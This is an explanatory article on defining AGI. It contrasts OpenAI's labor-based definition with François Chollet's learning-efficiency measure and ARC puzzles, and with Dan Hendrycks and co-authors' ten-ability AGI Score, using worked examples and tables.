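# Defining AGI by cognitive ability instead of paid work: François Chollet and Dan Hendrycks

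## Two ways to define AGI: paid work and cognitive abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general ability at about the human level. People disagree about what "general" and "human level" require, so the same AI system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. Labor-based definitions are based on the paid human work an AI can do, while cognitive definitions are based on whether it has the mental abilities of a person, even if no one would pay for its work. François Chollet, a computer scientist and former Google engineer, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, have each developed a cognitive definition.

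In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. Early ideas of a general machine included physical chores, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Robots lagged behind, and most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer. More recently, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, some have narrowed it further, to the "economically valuable" tasks among those.

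OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman did not specify a definition, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used OpenAI's old labor-based one. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, wrote that Astra had not met that definition because the public evidence did not yet show superiority at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzle tests Chollet started, found that Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person to solve the foundation's unfamiliar games, but wrote in *OpenAI's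 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

Others would have said years earlier that AGI had arrived. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says in an article by Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He separates generality from level of ability, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate. He considers a pocket calculator narrow, despite its superhuman ability. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, doesn't consider today's systems general because they have to read the entire internet first. More test results would not resolve this disagreement, because the two researchers disagree about what to test.

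Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those that require a full profile of human abilities or efficient learning. Without evidence that AI was actually substituting for workers, it was "indeterminate" under labor-based definitions. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date. Newer evidence would not remove the split between them, which comes from the definitions.

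### The case for defining AGI by paid work

The best-known labor-based definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The same sentence commits OpenAI to making sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the Charter also promises that the company will use its influence over AGI to keep anyone from unduly concentrating power. The definition therefore began as part of a pledge about who gains from the technology, which helps explain why it measures work.

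Other labor-based definitions set different thresholds for the share of tasks AI must be able to do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, wants AI that can do "98% of jobs" at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a human. For near-term debates he uses 95% of white-collar work, because robotics is advancing more slowly. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reads the Charter as requiring that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which is much stricter than "most".

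One reason to define AGI by paid work is that employment is what most people are worried about. Miessler, in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, accepts that a purer computer-science definition exists but argues for one built around "the thing that matters most to humans", which Miessler takes to be the replacement of human knowledge work. A finance ministry that wants to know what will happen to wages and income tax learns little from a score on memory tests. Todd adds the economic argument that AI with a narrower range than a person's remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can is closer to an expansion of the labor pool. Growth stayed at a steady 2% or so through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet, but Todd thinks true AGI might change that.

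This argument is a little weaker than its supporters would like. Todd's own list of systems to watch for includes AI that automates AI research, which could arrive before AI can do most other jobs and could speed up the developments that follow. If the purpose of defining AGI is to anticipate its consequences, waiting until AI can do "most work" may be too late.

A labor-based definition also doesn't require a theory of how minds work. Alan Turing similarly set aside the question of what it means for a machine to be intelligent and proposed a conversation test instead. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls being struck by Turing's 1950 paper and says that Turing "very smartly sidestepped the question." The Charter's approach is roughly the same, with a job in place of the conversation. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google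 DeepMind, whose own scheme grades AI by level of performance and not by employment, told Scientific American that her team also chose to look at what an AI can do rather than how it does it.

A labor-based definition is useful because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, which may never come. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik says in the same Scientific American article. If she is right, a test of general intelligence has nothing to measure, but we could still count the jobs a machine can do. But a labor-based definition cannot separate a machine that worked out how to do a job from one that had seen a million worked examples of it. Chollet cares mainly about this distinction, though an employer may not.

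A definition based on cognitive tests can leave out abilities that nobody has thought to test. David Rein of the research nonprofit METR points out in Science News that a model that passes the bar exam may still not perform like an expert lawyer in messy real conditions. The same article mentions skills people use at work that exams rarely test, such as noticing which problem is important, deciding what to do first, and knowing when to give up. Todd suspects that even full marks on Hendrycks's list of abilities would not be enough for AGI, because of "missing abilities that are hard to create a benchmark for." A job can require these abilities whether or not anyone has listed them. For example, a machine without tact will do badly at work that involves dealing with angry clients.

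This is the hardest argument for the labor standard for supporters of a cognitive definition to answer, since whoever writes a list of abilities may have left something out. But the labor market also leaves out unpaid activities that take plenty of ability, such as raising one's own children or learning an instrument for pleasure.

Aguilera Briones bluntly states the practical case for defining AGI by task performance: if a system produces expert-grade results across a wide span of paid cognitive work, asking for further proof of generality looks like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact." The objection is that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party making the claim usually picks the set. The Charter is less exposed to this objection because its task set is in principle the whole economy. But it doesn't settle which occupations count, how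 good the work must be, how much human supervision is allowed, or at what cost and speed the work must be done.

OpenAI now uses the term loosely. AGI used to be a trigger in its contract with Microsoft. When reporters asked in September whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the contractual link was gone and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the remark as proof that the word had become marketing. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) had already described the company's new principles as "less AGI".

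### What "most work" depends on

The word "most" in the Charter's definition is less precise than it looks, because the Charter doesn't say what unit to measure work in.

In an invented economy with ten tasks and a total wage bill of $100, AI outperforms people at six tasks that pay $5 each, or $30 together. People remain better at the other four, which pay $17.50 each, or $70 together. AI's share of the work is the total weight of the tasks where it outperforms people, divided by the total weight of all the tasks. The same AI does 60% of the work and passes if every task has equal weight, but does 30% and fails if each task is weighted by what it pays.

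| How the tasks are weighted | Tasks AI does better | Tasks people do better | AI's share | "Most work"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task counts once | 6 | 4 | 60% | Yes |
| Each task counts by its pay | $30 | $70 | 30% | No |
| Each counts once, after splitting each of the four human tasks in two | 6 | 8 | 43% | No |
| By pay, after AI cuts the price of its six tasks to $1 each | $6 | $70 | 8% | No |

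One weakness of counting tasks, shown in the third row, is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the work into tasks. For example, "manage the project" in a job description could count as one task or fifteen.

Pay seems a more solid measure, but a task's price tends to fall once a machine can do it cheaply. In the last row, AI has taken over all six of its tasks and driven the price of each down to a dollar, and its share of the economy's pay has dropped from 30% to about 8%. AI can therefore move further from a pay-weighted threshold measured at current prices even as it takes over more tasks. Some forecasters avoid this problem by fixing the baseline. One threshold that Aguilera Briones describes is the automation of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, judged by whether AI could do them and not by whether firms have adopted it. This test is harder to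 run, because it is difficult to establish that AI could do a job nobody has yet given it.

Small changes of wording can move forecasts by decades. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the even-odds date for the full automation of labor was 2116. The dates deserve little weight after the progress of 2026, but they are 69 years apart for two phrases that sound like descriptions of the same event.

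### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

Defining AGI by cognitive ability requires an account of what human mental ability consists of. Psychologists have worked on this for more than a century, mostly by giving people tests and studying how the scores correlate.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that this pattern reflects a single underlying quantity, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the pattern has held up across different tests, populations and cultures, and a single common component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. In people, *g* also strongly predicts job performance, so the cognitive and labor-based approaches are closer together for humans than they may be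 for machines.

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, such as *g*, that would explain why test scores correlate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is the only thing three tests have in common, and that it correlates 0.8 with a vocabulary test, 0.7 with a general-knowledge test and 0.6 with a picture puzzle. The correlation between any two tests should then be the product of their correlations with *g*: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for vocabulary and the puzzle, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and general knowledge. Now suppose that in the actual scores the first correlation is 0.48, as predicted, but the second is 0.75 instead of 0.56. The difference means that vocabulary and general knowledge share something the puzzle lacks, and the analyst adds a second, narrower factor to account for it.

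Repeating this over many tests produces layers of factors. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges them in a hierarchy with the general factor at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, and each covers narrow ones, such as vocabulary, that particular tests can isolate.

Two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallized intelligence, matter most for the argument about AI. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as working out the rule behind a grid of strange shapes and filling in the missing one. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired, such as the meaning of the word "mortgage".

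Psychologists dispute parts of this picture, especially the general factor. Some regard it as only a statistical summary, because separate mental processes that overlap or strengthen one another would produce the same correlations. Others object that a single factor hides informative differences between abilities and gives too much weight to analytical reasoning compared with creative and practical reasoning.

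A structure found in people may not carry over to machines. Krakauer treated AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Much of this apparently very strong *g* may be an effect of time, because newer models do better than older ones at everything, and most models learned from overlapping text. On a set of four benchmarks, the component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from after September 2024, when models specialized for reasoning arrived. The later figure rests on four models, so it is weak evidence at best. Krakauer also cites a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor across 591 models and concluded that it resembled crystallized intelligence, with little sign of the fluid kind.

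Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a machine with many skills could still rank low. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, proposes scoring AI on ten abilities drawn from CHC theory, with a well-educated adult as the standard.

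## Chollet: intelligence is efficient learning, not skill

A person who plays chess well must be good at learning in general, because nobody is born knowing the game and evolution did not prepare anyone for it. They must have learned it with abilities that would also work on many other things. A chess program can play well without such abilities if its engineers wrote in the strategy. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that AI researchers overlooked this difference for decades. They built machines to do tasks that take intelligence in humans, and those machines could do little else.

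In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of psychology and computer science, listed the abilities that people use to play chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers hoped that a machine would need them too. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without them in 1997, and its victory taught researchers little about human thought. Chollet saw the same pattern in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After 45,000 years' worth of practice, it beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

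AI researchers sometimes complain of an "AI effect", in which critics decide that a task never required intelligence once a machine masters it. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. In his view, the engineers used intelligence to write the program, but the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

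### How developers buy skill

Developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's word, with built-in knowledge or training data. An engineer can build in knowledge by writing out a chatbot's answer to every expected question, but few people would call that chatbot intelligent. The claim about data is more contentious, because a system that learns from examples seems to be doing what people do.

His counterexample is a hashtable, a lookup table that stores pairs of items and returns one when given the other. Suppose the table stores situations in a video game, each with a good move. An ordinary hashtable fails on any situation it doesn't contain, but Chollet's version returns the move for the most similar stored situation, so it generalizes a little. It also learns, because new entries improve its play. With unlimited data, developers can fill the table so densely that every new situation is close to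 a stored one, and it will play the game well. But adding entries doesn't increase how far it can generalize from a stored situation to a new one, because that depends only on how it measures similarity.

A system can therefore score well on a known task whether it generalizes well or hardly at all. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were close to the hashtable, though he allowed that their successors might generalize better. To show that they did, researchers would have to measure how much knowledge and data the systems had used, not just beat another human champion.

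Chollet considers task performance a "perfectly appropriate and effective" measure when doing the task as specified is the whole goal, so a company that wants a chess engine should judge it by how well it plays chess. The measure becomes inadequate when a system has to handle situations its creator did not plan for, or when someone wants to use it for something else.

### The argument applied to paid work

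The 2019 paper doesn't discuss labor-based definitions of AGI, but Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, does. Its guide to its tests, *ARC-AGI Series*, calls automating the majority of economically valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because developers can buy the skills that the work requires. The guide instead defines AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans." *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines it slightly more fully as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." Both definitions set a threshold for AGI, whereas the 2019 paper treated general intelligence as a matter of degree.

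In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet to suppose that someone records every remote worker's screen, trains a model on the recordings, and replaces all the workers. Chollet accepted that the model could do this by memorization, without being intelligent in his sense, because memorization can automate almost anything "as long as you don't have to deal with change." Patel then asked what intelligence is good for if brute force can replace it. Chollet answered that the world keeps changing. He said many insects get by on fixed behavior, and if the human environment had been predictable enough, evolution would have given people fixed behavior too.

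How well the labor standard tests intelligence depends largely on how much of a typical job stays the same, and Chollet was not entirely consistent about this. He told Patel that memorization could potentially automate many jobs, but also that programmers deal with novelty all the time, and that a boss would notice if a language model replaced a programmer "probably on the first day." If most jobs involve that much novelty, a machine that can do most jobs has to be a good learner, and the labor standard is a better test of intelligence than ARC Prize allows.

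His view of programming also became outdated. Less than two years later, *ARC-AGI-3* described worldwide recognition that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. The foundation attributed the agents' success to models that reason step by step, in fields where the model already has enough knowledge and can check exactly whether an answer is correct. It did not conclude that the agents were AGI, and argued that people can reason without so much knowledge of the field.

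Patel also suspected a double standard, since we say that a child who can solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, but that a model that can do the same has memorized it. Chollet granted that most of what people learn in school is memorization and that reasoning needs stored knowledge to build on, but he insisted that people can go beyond what they have stored. School exams can't settle whether machines can too, because the claim is about unfamiliar problems.

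### The formula

To measure learning and not skill, Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. A learning system trains on a task and then hands over a program, which takes the test without any further help from the learner. The program has the skill. The learner has the intelligence, which depends on how much it needed in order to produce that program. For the case where the aim is to be good enough at each task, the formula is:

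Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Task value | How much it matters to reach the threshold on this task |
| θ | Skill threshold | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| Σ p | Sum of probabilities | Adds up the possible courses of training that get the system to the threshold, weighting each by its probability p |
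| GD | Generalization difficulty | How far the behavior needed in the test differs from the simplest behavior that succeeds in training (0 to 1) |
| P | Priors | The share of the solution that the system holds before training (0 to 1) |
| E | Experience | The relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training, relative to the length of the solution |

The last three quantities use algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits need a program nearly as long as the digits themselves. Computers store programs as strings too, so H can measure how much of one program you would still have to write if you already had another.

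Generalization difficulty compares the shortest program that passes the test with the shortest one that does perfectly in training:

GD = H(test solution, given the training solution and the starting system) ÷ H(test solution)

Chollet describes this as the fraction of the solution that training "explains", but his equation gives the fraction left unexplained. The equation must be correct, because he says a task has zero difficulty if the simplest training solution also passes the test.

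Chollet uses a small example with points on a line to show that preparing for the future can require keeping information that looked useless in the past. In training, the point −0.75 has the label False and the point 0.15 has the label True. The simplest rule that fits is "positive numbers are True." This rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is True. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

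Priors are the part of the solution that is already in the starting system:

P = [ H(test solution) − H(test solution, given the starting system) ] ÷ H(test solution)

Only relevant knowledge counts, so the formula barely penalizes a system learning chess for knowing a great deal about opera. Similarly, only the experience a learner needs counts. If a fast learner needs only the first ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs a hundred, the formula counts ten steps for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one, even if both complete the whole course.

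Suppose two learners reach the same skill on the same task. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the value and the threshold are both 1, and training always succeeds.

| | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Learner B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

An employer who saw only the finished work would see no difference between them, but A scores nine times as high. If A reached the threshold in only half of its training runs, its score would drop to 0.5. If it always succeeded but needed twice as much experience, its score would be about 0.56.

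B has a lower generalization difficulty on the same task because its developers built in most of the solution. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers a score in two ways, by raising P and by limiting GD. With 80% of the solution built in, B has at most 20% left to work out, so GD can't exceed 0.2. Even if B needed almost no experience, it could not score above 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

### What the formula leaves open

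Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every string. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function can even stay within a fixed distance of that length. This complicates Chollet's suggestion that researchers might use a computable approximation of the formula as a target when they build AI.

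The choice of programming language causes another problem. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by a limited amount, which theorists usually ignore, but that amount can greatly change a ratio of two lengths. In Gurevich's example, the generalization-difficulty fraction has a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 100, so the task's difficulty is 0.01, nearly the lowest possible. In another language, both lengths are a million units greater, so the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1 and nearly the highest possible.

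Gurevich still likes the idea of intelligence as efficient learning and doesn't think it needs this mathematics, which seems right. The formula is useful mainly as a list of what a fair comparison must control for, and is a poor guide to exact scores.

Chollet's formula also doesn't determine which tasks matter. He calls the task value subjective, and for human-like intelligence he would give high value to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest. Someone could instead set each task's value to what it pays, and the formula would then measure how efficiently a system learns paid work. So Chollet's approach is compatible with caring about jobs, but it rules out counting the jobs a system can do without considering what it took to learn them.

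Chollet defends using humans as the frame of reference by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would not survive long on Venus. Human thinking is also broad but limited. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map and surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. He therefore calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense."

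Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, consider that a contradiction in terms, since an ability with limits is not general. The objection is mostly to the word "general", which Chollet could drop while keeping the rest of his theory. Goldfeder and colleagues also see an advantage in definitions based on learning, because the obvious thing to measure is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They fault OpenAI's definition because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks.

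*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't strictly need a constant rate, because it counts the total experience a learner needs to reach a skill threshold. But learning rates still affect the ranking. A learner that starts quickly and then stalls will rank above a slow starter if the threshold is low and below it if the threshold is high. Chollet requires any comparison to fix the threshold beforehand, which makes the ranking definite, but the result still depends on which threshold someone chooses.

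### The original ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to control roughly for the quantities in the formula. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid. The rule in one task is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another to extend a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

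Grids can be up to 30 cells on each side and use ten colors. The test-taker has to work out the size of the answer grid as well as its contents, gets three attempts, and earns credit only if every cell is right. The 2019 set had 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private.

ARC controls experience by giving everyone the same few demonstrations. To make the tasks require generalization, Chollet made each one different and intended the evaluation tasks to be new to developers as well as to their systems. Otherwise a developer could solve a puzzle and write the answer into the program. He avoided generating most of the tasks by computer because someone might reconstruct the generator and solve them all at once. To check that the tasks were feasible, he gave them to three people with high IQs, and each task was solved by at least one of them.

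Priors were harder to control, because nobody knows how to measure everything that a person or machine brings to a puzzle. Chollet's solution was to rely only on knowledge that everyone should have. He took the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that humans come with four basic systems of assumptions:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another by contact.
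- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has simple geometry, such as distance, direction, and inside versus outside.

The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats, all of which people have to learn about. ARC Prize points out that a question in English would disadvantage a machine without extensive training on text, as well as a person who doesn't speak English.

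Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Applied strictly, that rule might exclude every large language model, since these models absorb far more than core knowledge before they see a puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* states that no prior knowledge beyond core knowledge helps with the original puzzles. If that is true, the extra knowledge is no reason to exclude a model unless the model has practiced on thousands of similar grids.

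ARC also doesn't measure efficiency directly. The score is the share of tasks solved, so someone who sees the rule after one demonstration scores no higher than someone who needs all three. Chollet suggested an interactive version that would let test-takers request new examples and get feedback until they were reliably right, then score them on how much feedback they needed. *Continual-ARC* (2026) uses this kind of scoring on a long stream of puzzles, because ordinary ARC measures learning only within a single episode. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related ones.

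### Whether ARC measures more than skill at puzzles

A skeptic could apply Chollet's argument about chess to his own test and object that ARC may only measure aptitude for a particular class of abstract puzzle. Aguilera Briones calls this the sharpest criticism of the approach. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately diverse and easy for people, so failing them shows a real gap. Aguilera Briones finds the reply reasonable. It works better for failures than for successes, though, because a machine that solves the puzzles may have found a different way to do so than people use.

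Chollet himself listed several weaknesses of ARC. He had not measured how much generalization the tasks require, and nobody had established that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC. Its 1,000 tasks might overlap enough for shortcuts to work. All-or-nothing scoring was too crude, and psychologists had not settled which knowledge is innate.

The missing evidence about prediction is the most serious of these. To support the idea that a machine that solved ARC would be widely capable, Chollet noted that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at other mental tasks. But chess skill is also informative about people, and he had already explained at length why it is so uninformative about machines. He called his claims about ARC "highly speculative" and acknowledged that they might fail as Newell's hopes for chess had. ARC Prize is less cautious and describes its series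 as the only AI benchmark that measures progress toward general intelligence.

Developers can also produce skill at ARC by training on enough data. Chollet told Patel in 2024 that someone might make hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand, use a program to generate many more from them, and train on the results until they overlap with the test. Two years later, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the foundation believed something like this had happened to the first two versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence included the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which matched numbers to colors exactly as ARC does, even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code.

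This shows that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data, but not how much of its success came from that data. The foundation also credits such models with some real fluid intelligence. It thinks keeping the test puzzles secret is no longer enough if they closely resemble the public ones, so designers now have to make the private puzzles different in kind.

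## Hendrycks and co-authors: a score across ten human abilities

Chollet kept language and school subjects out of his puzzles so that success would depend on learning. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) test both directly in *A Definition of AGI*, because they want to know how many of an educated adult's mental abilities a machine has. The amount of training it needed doesn't affect the score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency," meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities.

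The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist whose papers on CHC theory are the basis for the scheme.

### From ten abilities to one number

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points and splits into narrower abilities worth between 1 and 6 points. The total is the AGI Score, and 100% means AGI. The table gives the scores published in October 2025 for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Newer models have since overtaken both.

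| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind briefly and changing it | 2 | 4 |
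| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

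GPT-4's nonzero scores, from highest to lowest, are 8, 6, 4, 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 27.

The same sum for GPT-5 is 10 + 10 + 9 + 7 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 57.

Hendrycks and his co-authors base these scores on tasks rather than a fixed exam. They describe the tasks, give sample questions and often name an existing benchmark with a pass mark. Anyone can test a system on the tasks by hand, and two graders may give different scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

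On-the-spot reasoning is close to what psychologists call fluid intelligence. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are moldy, and the system must say whether she is likely to know. Four of the ten points depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are puzzles made of grids of shapes. Hendrycks and his co-authors keep two private sets of these, with each puzzle both drawn and described in words. For each format, a system gets no points if it scores below the average person, one if it beats half of people, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. They list Chollet's ARC as a related test.

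The auditory questions are simpler, such as whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, what "glint" is without the "l", and which of two piano notes is higher. But most of the points are for transcribing speech and speaking naturally.

To test long-term memory storage, the tester shows the system something new and asks about it later in a separate session, with internet search and other outside tools switched off. The separate session matters because the system could otherwise look back at the earlier text instead of remembering it. The system might read a 3,000-word story and then, after "48 hours' worth of experiences", answer questions about the plot and the characters' motives. It might have to reproduce a limerick or a phone number, or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned two days before. A user might ask it always to use the Oxford comma and check a week later whether it still does.

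The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Nine out of ten people would lose points on the matrices alone, and full marks in mathematics require calculus with several variables. Hendrycks and his co-authors explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires.

### A jagged profile

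GPT-5 earned 29 of 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of 70 for the other seven abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". They found that the models did well where they could draw on large amounts of training data, and badly at some basic mental functions.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, mostly through gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It made no progress in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, three of the ten abilities. Both models could produce facts and ideas quickly, but they made up too many answers to earn any of the four points for accurate recall. In the speed tests, both models read, wrote and did arithmetic fast enough, but most of the other tests involve images, sound or moving a pointer, and GPT-5 was slow at those. Time that a model spends "thinking" about a simple question also counts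 against it.

A zero doesn't always mean that a model has no ability. For example, a system gets the two points for visual reasoning only if it passes every one of several benchmarks, including one on reading clocks. The zero for memory storage is more serious, because neither model had any appreciable ability to keep new information. Henning's *Continual Learning* explains that current models can't update their weights, the numbers they learned in training, once they are in use. A model therefore loses what a user tells it when that text is no longer available.

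### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the ways developers work around a model's missing abilities. Their main example is using a long context window, the text a model can take in at one time, in place of memory. A programmer can put an entire codebase into a large enough window, and the model can then answer questions about the project. But it has to process all of the code again next time, which is slow and expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't think the method can work for tasks that build up days or weeks of context.

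Their other example is search. Many AI products look facts up in a database or on the web, which reduces false answers but hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and can't store what it experiences afterward. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a real memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

One could object that workarounds should count, since people use them too. One reader commented on Todd's essay that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, so any human standard depends on which tools you allow. Hendrycks and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this, because they permit search for questions about current affairs. But the degree of reliance matters. Someone who has to reread a diary every morning to find out where they work has a memory disorder,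 unlike someone who just writes a shopping list. If a system with notes and a long context window could run a project for months without losing track, the case for giving it a zero would be much weaker, at least for anyone who cares mainly about results.

### "Human-level AI, not economy-level AI"

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish their definition from labor-based ones by saying it is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI." They compare a machine with one well-educated person, not with the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. An economy needs surgeons, electricians and tax lawyers, and nobody can do all of their jobs. A machine could therefore match an educated adult on every test and still be unable to do most paid work. The authors warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

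They also argue that making money doesn't show general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions and is not generally intelligent. This is a good objection to a profit threshold like the one OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used, which treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. It is much weaker against the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most economically valuable work. The comparison between one person and a whole economy is a better argument against that definition.

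Hendrycks and his co-authors use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for AI that meets the labor standard. It performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labor economically obsolete. Those tasks include physical work, which their definition of AGI leaves out. They also name "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without human help. Either could arrive before or after AGI. They leave economic measurement to other work without dismissing it, and their separate names let someone worried about jobs follow Replacement AI without settling what AGI means.

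### The trouble with adding up

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that giving every ability 10 points is a choice. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving it more weight. The researchers say this may not be true of AI, so they weight all ten abilities equally. GPT-5 would score 61% (67 of 110 points) if mathematics counted double, but 52% (57 of 110) if memory storage did.

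Neither change could affect whether a system counts as an AGI, because a system with full marks in everything scores 100% under any weights. The weights affect only how close to AGI a system appears to be.

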